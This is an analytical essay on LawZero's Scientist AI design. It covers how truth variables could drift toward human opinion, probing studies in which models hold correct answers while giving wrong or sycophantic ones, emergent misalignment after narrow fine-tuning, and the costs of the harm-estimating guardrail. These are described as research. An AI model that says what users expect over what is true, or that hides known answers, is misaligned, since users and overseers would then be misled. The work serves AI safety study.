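Suppose 1,000 documents each state whether the same compound is toxic, and each is right 95% of the time. If both answers are equally likely, encoding them separately takes 1,000 bits. Encoding them with a shared variable for whether the compound is toxic takes about 287 bits, 1 for the variable and about 0.29 for each document. Training therefore strongly favors a shared variable, but a variable for "what chemists say about this compound" would save just as many bits. The variable for actual toxicity has an advantage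 only if it also explains something other than people's statements, such as laboratory readings or hospital admissions, and only if these disagree with what chemists say.

Such disagreements are a tiny part of the training data. If the Predictor has learned the wrong meaning and gives a probability of 5% to each of 100 verified facts that contradict informed opinion, its loss rises by about 300 nats. At roughly 1,000 nats per passage, the loss on the whole reference run is about 4 × 10^11 nats, more than a billion times as much. A perfectly trained Predictor would still correct the error, but a real training run might never correct it unless the developers gave these facts much more weight. Even then, a large network could memorize the 100 exceptions and keep the wrong meaning everywhere else.

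Christiano and colleagues had considered similar remedies in 2021, including a penalty on complicated reporters. The penalty was meant to favor the direct translator, which only has to locate each concept in the predictor, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. Their counterexample was a predictor with a very large and unfamiliar internal model. Translating that model into human terms could be more complicated than simulating a person, because human reasoning doesn't get more complex as the predictor grows.

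Another remedy was to penalize inconsistent answers across many situations, which is close to LawZero's approach. Christiano and colleagues replied that a bad reporter could learn to give whatever answers look consistent to the people checking. They suspected that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. But they said this argument was far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might make honest answers much easier to compute than dishonest ones.

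LawZero's design leaves less to translate than the vault example because its latent variables are already sentences. Bengio and colleagues still describe the problem as only partially mitigated, because the network could hold beliefs that it never expresses as statements. They argue informally for the dominance of facts and the anchoring of their meaning, and present both as premises that experiments must test. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the program might be hard, he said the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He thinks it shouldn't but couldn't completely rule it out.

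Bengio and colleagues argue that drift would be dangerous only if many errors all hid the same harm. Where a statement's meaning is poorly anchored, they want the Predictor to report more uncertainty or the system to withhold its answer. That would be safer, but it would make the system least useful in the subjects with the fewest verified facts. This approach also requires the Predictor to detect that the meaning is uncertain, and a Predictor that has learned to interpret statements as "what people would say" could be quite confident.

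### How far truth carries over to new subjects

No one has published a test of these premises on a trained Predictor. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary language models, where researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the network's internal activity whether a statement is true. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

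Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, models given "Bob" accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. They trained probes only on the easiest questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on the hardest with "Bob". On these hard questions, a probe that followed the systematic errors had an average AUROC of 0.53, and the best achievable was about 0.87. The best probe recovered 75% of the difference. So the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, and labels on easy questions were enough to recover much of it.

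The labels made a large difference. The two unsupervised methods recovered only 15% and 36% when Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions and used labels only to tell true from false at the end. But the setup was favorable in one respect, because fine-tuning had taught every model the correct answers in Alice's contexts, whereas a world model is not guaranteed to have learned the correct answers about medieval taxes.

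A later method did much better without labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label a set of statements so that each label was easy to predict from all the others. They added simple logical rules, for example that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. The program started with a few random labels, typically eight, then added or changed one label at a time, usually keeping changes that improved the score. Models trained on the resulting labels did as well as models trained on correct labels, both on TruthfulQA and at checking solutions to grade-school math problems.

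The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because a model that labelled by popular opinion would do badly on questions about misconceptions. In another test, the method was 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man, while human annotators were 60% accurate. A pure human simulator would have scored about as low as the annotators. However, the internet contains many corrections of popular misconceptions, so the TruthfulQA result may show only that the model can tell informed opinion from popular opinion, which is easier than telling truth from informed opinion.

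The method finds whatever distinction is most natural to the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than chance, because the pretrained model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with the quality of a poem. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model. LawZero's anchoring argument also relies on short descriptions, so it could fail in the same way if some other distinction is simpler than truth.

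Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for such failures. They used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with unrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the task was to sort the statements by accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. In mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the two solutions also lowered performance. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers was not reliable either. Combining labelled easy examples with unsupervised training helped only partly.

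These experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, and a model that small may lack the information needed to determine whether many political claims are true. Still, verified facts about politics are scarce, so a world model would have to rely on this kind of carry-over there.

Canavan and colleagues found that existing methods also did worse when the training set had very few false examples or none. LawZero's dataset contains only true observations. Negating them gives an equal number of false statements, but these may be easy to recognize by their wording, so the developers may also need natural-sounding false statements.

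The most direct evidence on how many subjects need labels comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction) and 4,000 about ethical behavior. In a model with 70 billion parameters, probes trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the other four. But the probes were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the user's expectations.

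Probes trained on the second situation had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, well below chance. This means they ranked false statements above true ones about 72% of the time, an example of the flipped ambiguity in a real network. They had apparently learned to detect whether a statement matched what the user expected.

Training one probe on all the situations together restored good performance in each of them. So the network contained a general signal for truth, but labels from ordinary subjects were not enough to find it. When Ying and colleagues changed the network's activity along directions specific to one subject, the model became more confident in correct answers, but changing it along the general direction slightly reduced this confidence. A network can therefore contain a general signal for truth without using it to produce its answers.

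Later training made the problem worse. Probes trained on ordinary subjects had an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting agreement with the user in the original pretrained model, and 0.62 after the developer turned it into a chat assistant. LawZero's Predictor would not go through that kind of training, which might help, but an AUROC of 0.74 is still too low to rely on.

For a world model, these results favor spreading verified statements over many subjects and social situations instead of collecting millions in one. At C$5 per statement, 1,200 statements in each of 1,000 subjects would cost C$6 million. LawZero can afford this, but money would not help with subjects in which nobody can check the answer.

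### Checking what the variable means

Bengio and colleagues list several tests for a trained Predictor. One uses matched pairs of statements that differ only in form, such as "The contractor said that the bridge is safe" and "The bridge is safe". If the data record the contractor's claim, the first statement should get a probability near 1 and the second a lower probability. A second test rewords or translates a statement, which should leave its probability unchanged. A third checks that contradictory statements are not both probable, and that a statement is never more probable than something that follows from it. The last test uses factual statements on subjects for which the training data contained mostly claims.

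These tests take little computing. Running 10,000 statements in ten versions each, with 100 tokens per version, takes 2 × 10^17 operations, or about 0.002% of the reference run. They would catch a Predictor that confuses a claim with the fact it describes, or whose answers depend on wording. But a Predictor that had learned "what informed people would say" could pass the first three tests, because informed people also distinguish claims from facts, understand paraphrases and avoid contradictions. In his talk, Bengio also suggested comparing the variables' meanings with those in a normal language model. This comparison has the same weakness, because a normal model learned its meanings from what people write.

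The fourth test could detect this error if the testers had verified answers that contradict informed opinion. They could hold back such facts for an entire subject during training, along with every text that reports them. Using dated records, for example, the developers could train a Predictor only on texts from before an experiment that overturned an accepted belief, include the raw measurements available at the time, and ask what the experiment would find. With 400 such facts, the margin of error on the Predictor's accuracy would be about five percentage points. Finding 400 cases in which experts missed the right answer even though the earlier evidence pointed to it would be much harder than running the test.

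## Starting from a pretrained language model

Reusing an existing language model would save more computing than any other change to the design. With four explanations per passage, the basic variational design takes 7.2 times as much computing as next-token prediction, or 8.6 × 10^22 operations on the text of the reference run. Adapting an existing language model on a tenth of that text reduces the total to 8.6 × 10^21 operations, which is less than the reference run. LawZero nevertheless plans to train its Predictor from scratch, partly because an existing model may carry over the imitation that the design is meant to avoid.

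### Which parts to reuse

Starting from a pretrained language model saves the most computing when someone else has already trained that model. A developer who has to train it first needs another 1.2 × 10^22 operations, which brings the total to 1.72 times the reference run. This total is still less than a quarter of the computing needed to train from scratch.

Adaptation also reduces the work on data. Rewriting a tenth of the corpus into contextualized records takes 7% of the reference run's compute, compared with 67% for the whole corpus. The 80 million verified factual observations assumed earlier, at 25 tokens each, total 2 billion tokens. They would be 1% of the full corpus but could be 10% of the adaptation text, which would give these scarce facts ten times the weight without repeating them.

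The developer can update all the old weights or use low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes them and trains a small correction to some of them. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix holds about 17 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it is the product of two thin matrices that together hold 131,072. Low-rank fine-tuning doesn't need derivatives for the frozen weights, so it takes about 4N operations per token instead of 6N.

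The table compares the options when each passage has four explanations. It assumes that a network trained from scratch must learn from all the text and that a reused network learns from a tenth of it.

| What starts from the old model | Training computing, relative to the reference run |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 |
| Inference network only | 5.6 |
| Generator only | 4.3 |
| Both networks, updating all weights | 0.72 |
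| Both networks, low-rank fine-tuning | 0.50 |

Starting only one of the two networks from a pretrained model saves less than half of the computing, because the other must still be trained on every passage, with explanations and scores for each. In LawZero's design, building the Explainer on a pretrained model while training the Predictor from scratch would therefore save about a fifth of the computing.

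A more cautious developer could use the old model only to label the data. The new system would then contain none of the old model's weights, but it could still learn from its labelling mistakes, and training would take as much computing as before.

The generator and the inference network have tasks close to what a language model is pretrained to do. A pretrained model can already estimate the probability of a passage that follows an explanation, as the generator must, and write an explanation that follows a passage, as the inference network must. Hu and colleagues used a single pretrained model for both.

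Without a pretrained model, the inference network would start by writing gibberish. Ruan and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also began their experiments on written reasoning with pretrained models, so their results are weak evidence that the design works from scratch. A developer who does not want to use old weights would first have to teach the inference network to write, perhaps by next-token prediction on contextualized records. The multiple of 7.2 does not include that stage.

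Reusing a pretrained model as the generator could make posterior collapse more likely, because the model already predicts text well without an explanation. But it has also learned to use whatever text comes before a passage, and the model that Ruan and colleagues adapted made some use of the content of its written thoughts.

### Evidence from conversions to diffusion

Researchers have repeatedly converted next-token models into diffusion models. These conversions are the best available evidence on how much more training a pretrained model needs to switch to a new objective.

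In *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models* (2024), Gong, Agarwal and colleagues converted GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 127 million to 7 billion parameters into diffusion models. They used fewer than 200 billion tokens and judged the results competitive with the originals. *SDAR* (2025) describes converting models to block-by-block diffusion with 50 billion tokens. In a separate comparison, starting from a next-token model consistently gave better results than starting from a diffusion model, even though the final system uses diffusion.

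*BYOD* (Kuiper and Bagheri, 2026) lists the training budgets of several such systems and of its own system, which used low-rank fine-tuning. The table compares some of these budgets, and SDAR's, with the budget of LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch.

| Model | Tokens of diffusion training | Share of LLaDA's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B, from scratch | 2.3 trillion | 100% |
| Dream 7B | 580 billion | 25% |
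| Efficient-DLM 8B | 500 billion | 22% |
| DiffuLLaMA 7B | 65 billion | 2.8% |
| SDAR | 50 billion | 2.2% |
| BYOD, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.1 billion | 0.004% |

The assumption that adaptation needs a tenth of the text falls within this range, but the range is wide and the models differ in quality. Kuiper and Bagheri converted each of their models in three to four hours on one graphics chip. They estimate that renting the chip cost about $11, compared with about $675,000 for LLaDA's training run. On nine tests, their converted models averaged 49% to 51%, close to LLaDA's 52%, but the original next-token models averaged 59% to 72%.

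Most of the loss was in mathematics and programming. The converted Gemma 2 scored 64.0% on grade-school mathematics problems, down from the original's 87.2%, and 25.6% on HumanEval, a programming test, down from 74.0%. Its MMLU score rose from 64.8% to 68.8%, but the training data included practice questions from MMLU. Doubling the training of the converted Llama model added only half a point to its average, so low-rank fine-tuning on more of the same data may not be enough to recover the lost skills.

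Larger conversions have come much closer to the original models. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) converted models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. They warn that switching the objective all at once often makes training unstable and destroys much of what the model knew. Instead, they treat next-token prediction as diffusion with blocks of one token. They gradually enlarge the blocks to 4,096 tokens, train at that size on a large corpus, and then shrink them again.

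The smaller converted model averaged 64.3 on a broad set of tests, compared with 65.8 for its next-token counterpart. The larger one averaged 73.2, compared with 72.2. The averages don't show some losses on hard problems, such as those in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where the smaller converted model scored 36.7 and its counterpart 47.7. Both kinds of model also had further training as assistants, so conversion is not the only difference between them.

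A developer could also use this gradual approach to train a latent-variable model. With an empty explanation, the generator is an ordinary next-token predictor, so the developer could start with empty explanations and lengthen them step by step. Nobody has yet tested whether this would prevent the loss of knowledge or just make the generator more likely to keep predicting text without using the explanations.

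How well conversion works also depends on the starting model. *TESS 2* (2025) compares four models after about 2 billion tokens of conversion. Mistral adapted well and reached a lower loss than training from scratch, but Llama 2 and Llama 3 adapted poorly, even though Llama 3 was the stronger next-token model. The researchers suspected that the Llama models needed more training. A developer who plans to use a tenth of the text could therefore need much more for some models.

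Small converted models can still perform much worse than next-token predictors. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) reports a perplexity of 28.7 for a converted model with 364 million parameters, compared with 18.9 for a GPT-2 model of similar size fine-tuned for next-token prediction. The gap was smaller for larger models, falling from 14.1 points at the smallest size tested to 2.0 at the largest size with a comparison.

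These results show that a pretrained model can keep much of its ability when its training objective changes. But a diffusion model still learns to reproduce words that people wrote. The Predictor instead has to learn to output the probability that a statement is true, and none of the conversions tested that change.

### Why LawZero wants a fresh start

Bengio and colleagues (2026, Remark 3.27) rule out starting the Predictor from a language model pretrained on raw text, because the Predictor may train only on contextualized data. But they add that experiments that fine-tune such a model on contextualized data with the new objective could provide evidence about the design's safety and reasoning.

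The remark applies only to the Predictor. The Explainer proposes statements but doesn't decide whether they are true, so reusing an old model for it seems less risky. A biased Explainer could still leave out a statement that matters, such as "The contractor falsified the inspection".

An old chatbot would be a worse starting point than a model trained only on text. Its developers have usually rewarded it for answers that people liked, which LawZero's design forbids. Ying and colleagues found that chat training can also make it harder to detect when a model is merely agreeing with the user.

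The starting point also affects the mathematical argument for safety. Bengio and colleagues treat training as a random process that could produce many different Predictors. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, after the guardrail has checked them, raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit compared with withholding every answer. They then group Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss and prove that

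probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at the start of training. C is the most that training can multiply this share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is short, and the main question is whether R and C are small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages for each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% probability and the mistakes were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, since the theorem does not assume independence.

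Independence is much less plausible for a pretrained model, because a single learned tendency could cause all 10,000 mistakes. For example, the model might have learned to write like someone who plays down risks. If one in 1,000 reused models had a tendency strong enough to make it dangerous, R would be at least 0.001. With C at 1,000, the bound would be at least 1 and so would provide no guarantee.

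Starting every run from the same saved weights also breaks one of the theorem's formal conditions, which is that training must never reach a set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. The first update produces such a Predictor. Adding random noise to the weights could restore the condition, but it would not make an inherited tendency any rarer.

A developer could instead count the old model's pretraining as part of the training process. The starting point would then be random, and R could be as small as Bengio and colleagues hope, but C would have to cover pretraining too. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because their objective has no direct link to danger, so training could favor dangerous Predictors only by accident. Next-token prediction doesn't reward harmful consequences either, but it rewards accurate imitation of people, some of whom deceive others. That could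 raise the share of dangerous models by a very large factor.

Bengio and colleagues see another advantage in training from scratch. A new network can start with all its probabilities near 50%, while a dangerous mistake might require it to put the probability of harm below 1%. The new network therefore starts far from that kind of mistake, whereas a pretrained model may already give confident answers. This advantage is less clear for the guardrail they define, which compares the estimated risk of releasing an answer with the estimated risk of withholding it. If a network returns 50% for both, the difference is zero and the guardrail lets the answer through.

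Training from scratch does not settle the matter, because neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. A Predictor trained from scratch would also learn how people deceive, since it needs that knowledge to explain their communication acts. And if training reached the exact minimum of the objective, the starting point would make no difference, because only the Bayesian posterior has zero loss. But reusing a pretrained model saves computing by shortening training, which also leaves less time for the new objective to remove tendencies learned in pretraining.

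### Evidence on inherited habits

A Predictor might inherit a tendency to repeat nearby text. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested this tendency by putting a single sentence before simple factual questions. For example, "Which country is Tokyo in?" might follow "Tokyo is part of France", which is false, or "Paris is part of France", which is true but irrelevant.

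| Model | No added sentence | True sentence about something else | False sentence about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, text prediction only | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to follow instructions | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, text prediction only | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained to follow instructions | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |

The drop to 22.4% is not clearly an error by the standards of Scientist AI. If a query includes "Tokyo is part of France" as a fact, the Predictor should treat it as true. A fairer test would include "A forum user wrote that Tokyo is part of France", which should hardly change the answer.

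The true but irrelevant sentence is stronger evidence because it should make no difference under either reading, yet it cut Llama's accuracy by 35 points and Gemma's by 49. A Predictor that behaved this way would give different probabilities depending on which unrelated records were in the query. It might also rate a claim as more probable simply because the context repeats its words.

Later instruction training weakened the habit. It reduced the loss from an irrelevant sentence to about 6 points in both models, but Llama still lost 24 points when the sentence was false. Liu and Chu also found that switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads, the units that move information between words, roughly halved the added probability of repeating the sentence. This lowered average accuracy on questions without an added sentence by 2.3 points. A developer might therefore be able to remove the habit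 from a reused model, but would first have to know to look for it.

Language models converted to diffusion provide some evidence on whether training on a new objective replaces a model's old ways of computing an answer. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models with their converted versions. For each task, they identified the 1,000 internal connections that contributed most to correct answers.

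One task was to work out from a short story who received an object, which a model can do by reading from left to right. Qwen2.5 and its converted version shared about 320 of their top 1,000 connections on this task. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, they shared only about 16, and the converted model did the important computation in much earlier layers. It also solved 47.7% of these puzzles, compared with 23.6% for Qwen2.5.

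The pattern was less clear on the other two tasks and in the Llama-based pair, where fewer connections survived overall. Still, the results suggest that a new objective changes the computation most where the old method works badly. This is a concern for the Predictor because what people would say almost always matches the truth, and a reused model could keep predicting it in all those cases. A Predictor trained from scratch could learn to do the same, but it would not start out that way.

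Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a language model broadly misaligned, according to *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite. For developers reusing a pretrained model, this suggests that a modest amount of new training can change its general behavior, perhaps for the better. But it also suggests that the model may have harmful patterns of behavior that an apparently unrelated change can bring out.

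The TruthfulQA results of Wen and colleagues suggest that pretrained models already encode information about what is true, which is one reason to reuse them. A network trained from scratch would have to learn both the language and this information from contextualized records, which would take at least ten times the computing. This is a strong reason to build a research prototype from a pretrained model, but a weaker one for a guardrail, whose value depends on not making the same mistakes as the language models it checks.

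### Comparing the two starts

A small experiment could measure how much the starting point matters. Suppose each model has 400 million parameters, about the size of the smallest models in which Mallen and colleagues successfully probed for truth. If the full text has 8 billion tokens, plain next-token training takes 1.9 × 10^19 operations, or 0.16% of the reference run.

| Model | Start | Further training | Operations |
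|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random weights | New objective on all the text | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| B | Pretrained | New objective on a tenth of the text | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| C | Pretrained | New objective on all the text | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| D | Pretrained | Next-token prediction on a tenth of the text, with the same labels | 1.9 × 10^18 |

With one shared pretraining run, the four models take about 3.1 × 10^20 operations, or 2.6% of the reference run. Running everything five times with different random seeds would take 13%. If model A cannot learn to write explanations, it will need an additional training stage on contextualized records.

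All the models should answer the same questions about what is true. Some questions should include an irrelevant sentence, others should include a false claim attributed to a named source, and some should be about verified facts that contradict informed opinion. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about four percentage points.

B differs from A in both its starting point and its amount of training, so comparing only those two would be misleading. Model C separates the two effects. If B repeats popular errors but C does not, enough training removes them, but the developer has to give up much of the saving. If C still repeats them and A doesn't, the starting weights are the likely cause. If A repeats them as well, the problem lies in the objective or the data, and training from scratch would not solve it. Model D shows how much of any improvement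 comes from the labels alone.

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their safety bound by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Comparing A and C at equal loss would follow the same logic. The experiment could expose a common inherited fault, but it could not show that dangerous Predictors are as rare as the bound requires. Even if all five reused models were harmless, the true share of dangerous ones could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

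## The cost of answering a question after training

A developer trains a model once but runs it for every question, so a design that takes a lot of computing to train can still use less overall if each answer takes little. Scientist AI has a fast way of answering and a slow one. The fast way takes far less computing than a standard model that reasons before it replies. The slow way takes slightly more than a model that reasons briefly, and LawZero's safety check can triple that amount.

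### One pass or an average over explanations

Bengio and colleagues call the fast way "system 1" and the slow way "system 2", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for intuition and deliberation. In system 1, the Predictor reads the question and returns a probability. In system 2, the Explainer first writes several short lists of relevant statements. For each list, the Predictor draws a truth value for every statement and then answers the question as though those values were correct. The system returns the average:

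answer ≈ (1/K) × [ Q(y | x, z₁) + ... + Q(y | x, z_K) ]

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, z₁ to z_K are the K explanations with their truth values, and Q is the Predictor's estimate. This is Monte Carlo averaging, which replaces a sum over all explanations with an average over a random sample.

In the bridge example, suppose the only relevant statement is "The contractor inspected the bridge". Given the report, the Predictor assigns this statement a probability of 0.75. It estimates the probability that the bridge is safe as 0.97 if the statement is true and 0.85 if it is false. The exact average is 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.94. If 10 of 16 draws are true instead of the expected 12, the system returns 0.925.

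A perfect Predictor would give the same answer in one pass. Averaging may help an imperfect one because a network's quick answers can be incoherent, and the steps of an argument can be easier to judge than its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues compare an explanation to a proof sketch, which can make people more confident in a conjecture. Nobody has measured how much averaging would improve the Predictor's answers.

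By the counting rule, one pass over a 200-token question takes 400N operations. With 16 explanations of 100 tokens each, the Explainer processes the question (400N) and generates 1,600 tokens (3,200N). The Predictor then processes the question with each explanation, 300 tokens at a time (9,600N). The total is 13,200N operations, 33 times as many as one pass over the question alone.

That total is for an Explainer as large as the Predictor, and a Predictor that estimates the truth values and the answer in the same pass. If the Predictor makes a separate pass over everything for each of five statements and another for the answer, the multiple rises to 153. If 180 of the 200 tokens are context and the Predictor processes them only once, the multiple falls to about 20.

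A standard model that replies immediately also takes about 400N. One that first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10,400N, or 26 times as much. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that reasoning typically took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per question on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Way of answering | Operations | Relative to one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor in one pass, or standard model without reasoning | 400N | 1 |
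| Standard model, 5,000 tokens of reasoning | 10,400N | 26 |
| Predictor with 16 explanations | 13,200N | 33 |
| Predictor with 64 explanations | 51,600N | 129 |
| Standard model, 30,000 tokens of reasoning | 60,400N | 151 |

The run-time gap therefore depends on the standard model used for comparison. Averaging over 16 explanations takes 33 times as much computing as an immediate reply, but only 1.3 times as much as brief reasoning and about a fifth as much as long reasoning.

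Averaging compares better on price than on operation counts, because most of the tokens it uses are input, which is priced lower than output. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) gives DeepSeek's peak prices for its V4 Pro model in September 2026 as $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. At those rates, the answer with 16 explanations would cost about 1.3 cents and the answer with 5,000 tokens of reasoning about 2.0 cents. For the four models that *Reasoning Shift* lists, output cost roughly three to eight times as much as input.

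Averaging could also be faster, because the Explainer can write all 16 explanations at once, while a chain of reasoning has to be written in order. At the earlier estimate of almost 7 milliseconds per token, 100 tokens take 0.7 seconds and 5,000 take 33 seconds.

### Sampling error and rare harms

If single estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 16 independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.2 / √16 = 0.05. Halving that to 0.025 takes 64 explanations, which together use about five times as much computing as the brief reasoning.

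A system could save computing by averaging over explanations only on hard questions. If it used 16 explanations for one question in ten and a single pass for the rest, it would use an average of 1,680N per question, or 4.2 times one pass. But it would need a way to recognize hard questions, and if the Predictor assigned high probability to a wrong answer in one pass, its output would not show that the question needed more explanations.

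An error of 0.05 matters little for a forecast near 50%, but safety decisions often depend on much smaller probabilities. Suppose an answer leads to harm only if the user is planning an attack, which is true of one user in 10,000. Sixteen random explanations would include an attack only 0.16% of the time, so the system would nearly always estimate the risk as zero. Estimating the risk to within 10% of its true value would take about a million explanations. At N = 10^10, that is 8 × 10^18 operations per question, so 1,500 questions would take as much computing as the reference run.

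Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing the dangerous case more often than it occurs and giving it less weight. If the system samples an attack half the time, each of those samples gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The average is still 0.0001, and 16 samples estimate it to within 25%. Ordinary sampling would need about 160,000 samples for the same accuracy.

The method requires the Explainer to propose the attack and the Predictor to assign it an accurate probability. If the Predictor's figure of one in 10,000 is ten times too low, the estimated risk will also be ten times too low, however many samples the system draws.

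### Errors that more samples do not remove

Suppose the Explainer never generates "The contractor falsified the inspection", and the Predictor doesn't account for this possibility unless an explanation mentions it. If the omission shifts every answer by 0.1, the typical total error with 16 explanations is √(0.1² + 0.05²), or about 0.112. With 64 explanations it is about 0.103, and it never falls below 0.1. As explanations were added, the samples would agree more closely on the wrong answer, so their spread would be a misleading guide to accuracy.

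To reduce such omissions, Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates. For smaller errors, they proposed estimating a confidence interval and applying a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. If the limit on risk is 1% and the estimate is 0.7% with a margin of 0.5 points, the system should withhold the answer because the interval extends to 1.2%.

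A more cautious rule uses the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts instead of the average. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested such rules in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, using a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 theories about their rewards. A reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the game. Guardrails based on the average risk prevented all explosions when the risk threshold for rejecting an action was low, but allowed many when it was higher. The most cautious rules prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little reward.

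The program could check all 1,024 theories because each was just a list of ten binary digits. Writing and scoring 1,024 explanations in words would take about 2,000 times as much computing as one pass. The 2024 paper also states that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. It leaves an efficient search for the most cautious theory as an open problem.

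### The check before each release

LawZero's design requires at least three predictions for every answer it releases. The Predictor estimates the answer, the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer, and the probability of the same harm if it does not. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% risk of harm from releasing that figure, so the system withholds it.

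The formal rule limits how much an answer can raise the log-odds of harm, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). If the risk in the toxin example were 5% without the answer, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by 2.1. An answer that raised a risk from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 would raise them by 2.3, which is slightly worse under the rule. The check therefore needs accurate estimates of very small probabilities, and ordinary sampling is least accurate for these. In the attack example, 16 random explanations would usually give the same estimate with and without the answer, so the system would release the answer.

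Small risks also add up over many answers. In the 2024 paper, 25 actions that each have a 10% risk of causing an explosion have a 93% chance of causing at least one. If a system may add at most 1% to the probability of a disaster over a million answers, each answer can add only about a one-in-100-million chance.

Some answers need a further step because publishing them changes the outcome. Suppose a bridge would be congested on Monday with probability 0.8 if nobody published a forecast, and publishing a forecast of q lowers this to 0.8 − 0.5q because drivers stay away. Publishing 0.8 would make the true probability 0.4, and publishing 0.4 would make it 0.6. The system has to find a forecast that remains correct after publication, which here is 0.533. It can start at 0.8 and repeatedly run the Predictor on the assumption that the latest value is published. This gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and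 0.525, so five further predictions bring the forecast within 0.01 of the correct value.

There may also be several consistent forecasts. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure, while a forecast that it will survive can help it survive. Bengio and colleagues would use ordinary program code to choose between them by explicit rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lower estimated risk of harm. The system would then have to estimate that risk for each forecast. Questions about the past, or about things that no forecast can affect, do not need this step.

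| Predictions for one answer | Operations | Relative to 5,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Three, each in one pass | 1,200N | 0.12 |
| Three, each averaged over 16 explanations | 39,600N | 3.8 |
| Three plus five consistency steps, all averaged | 105,600N | 10.2 |

The two harm predictions can use the same explanations of past events, such as the user's intentions, because releasing an answer cannot change the past. This reduces the second total to 36,000N and makes the comparison more precise, since both estimates then contain much of the same sampling error.

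Standard models can have safety checks too. A separate classifier with a tenth of the model's parameters, processing the question and all 5,000 tokens of reasoning, would add 1,040N to the model's 10,400N, or 10%. LawZero first plans to use the Predictor as a guardrail for a standard model, where it would need to make only the two harm predictions. For a 200-token description of an action, these would add 8% to the model's computation if each took a single pass, or about 220% with averaging and shared explanations.

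### When the training pays for itself

The extra training for amortized inference pays for itself once the number of questions exceeds

break-even number = extra training operations / operations saved per question

With four explanations per passage, training the basic variational design takes 7.4 × 10^22 more operations than next-token prediction, or 6.2 more reference runs. If a fresh search would need 1,000 explanations to answer a question as well as the trained Explainer does with 16, the Explainer saves 7.9 × 10^15 operations per question. The savings would equal the extra training computation after about 9.5 million questions.

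The same rule can compare Scientist AI with a standard reasoning model, assuming that their answers are equally good.

| Scientist AI's predictions | Standard model's reasoning | Saved per question | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in one pass | 5,000 tokens | 10,000N | 740 million |
| Three, each in one pass | 5,000 tokens | 9,200N | 810 million |
| Three, averaged | 5,000 tokens | Nothing | Never |
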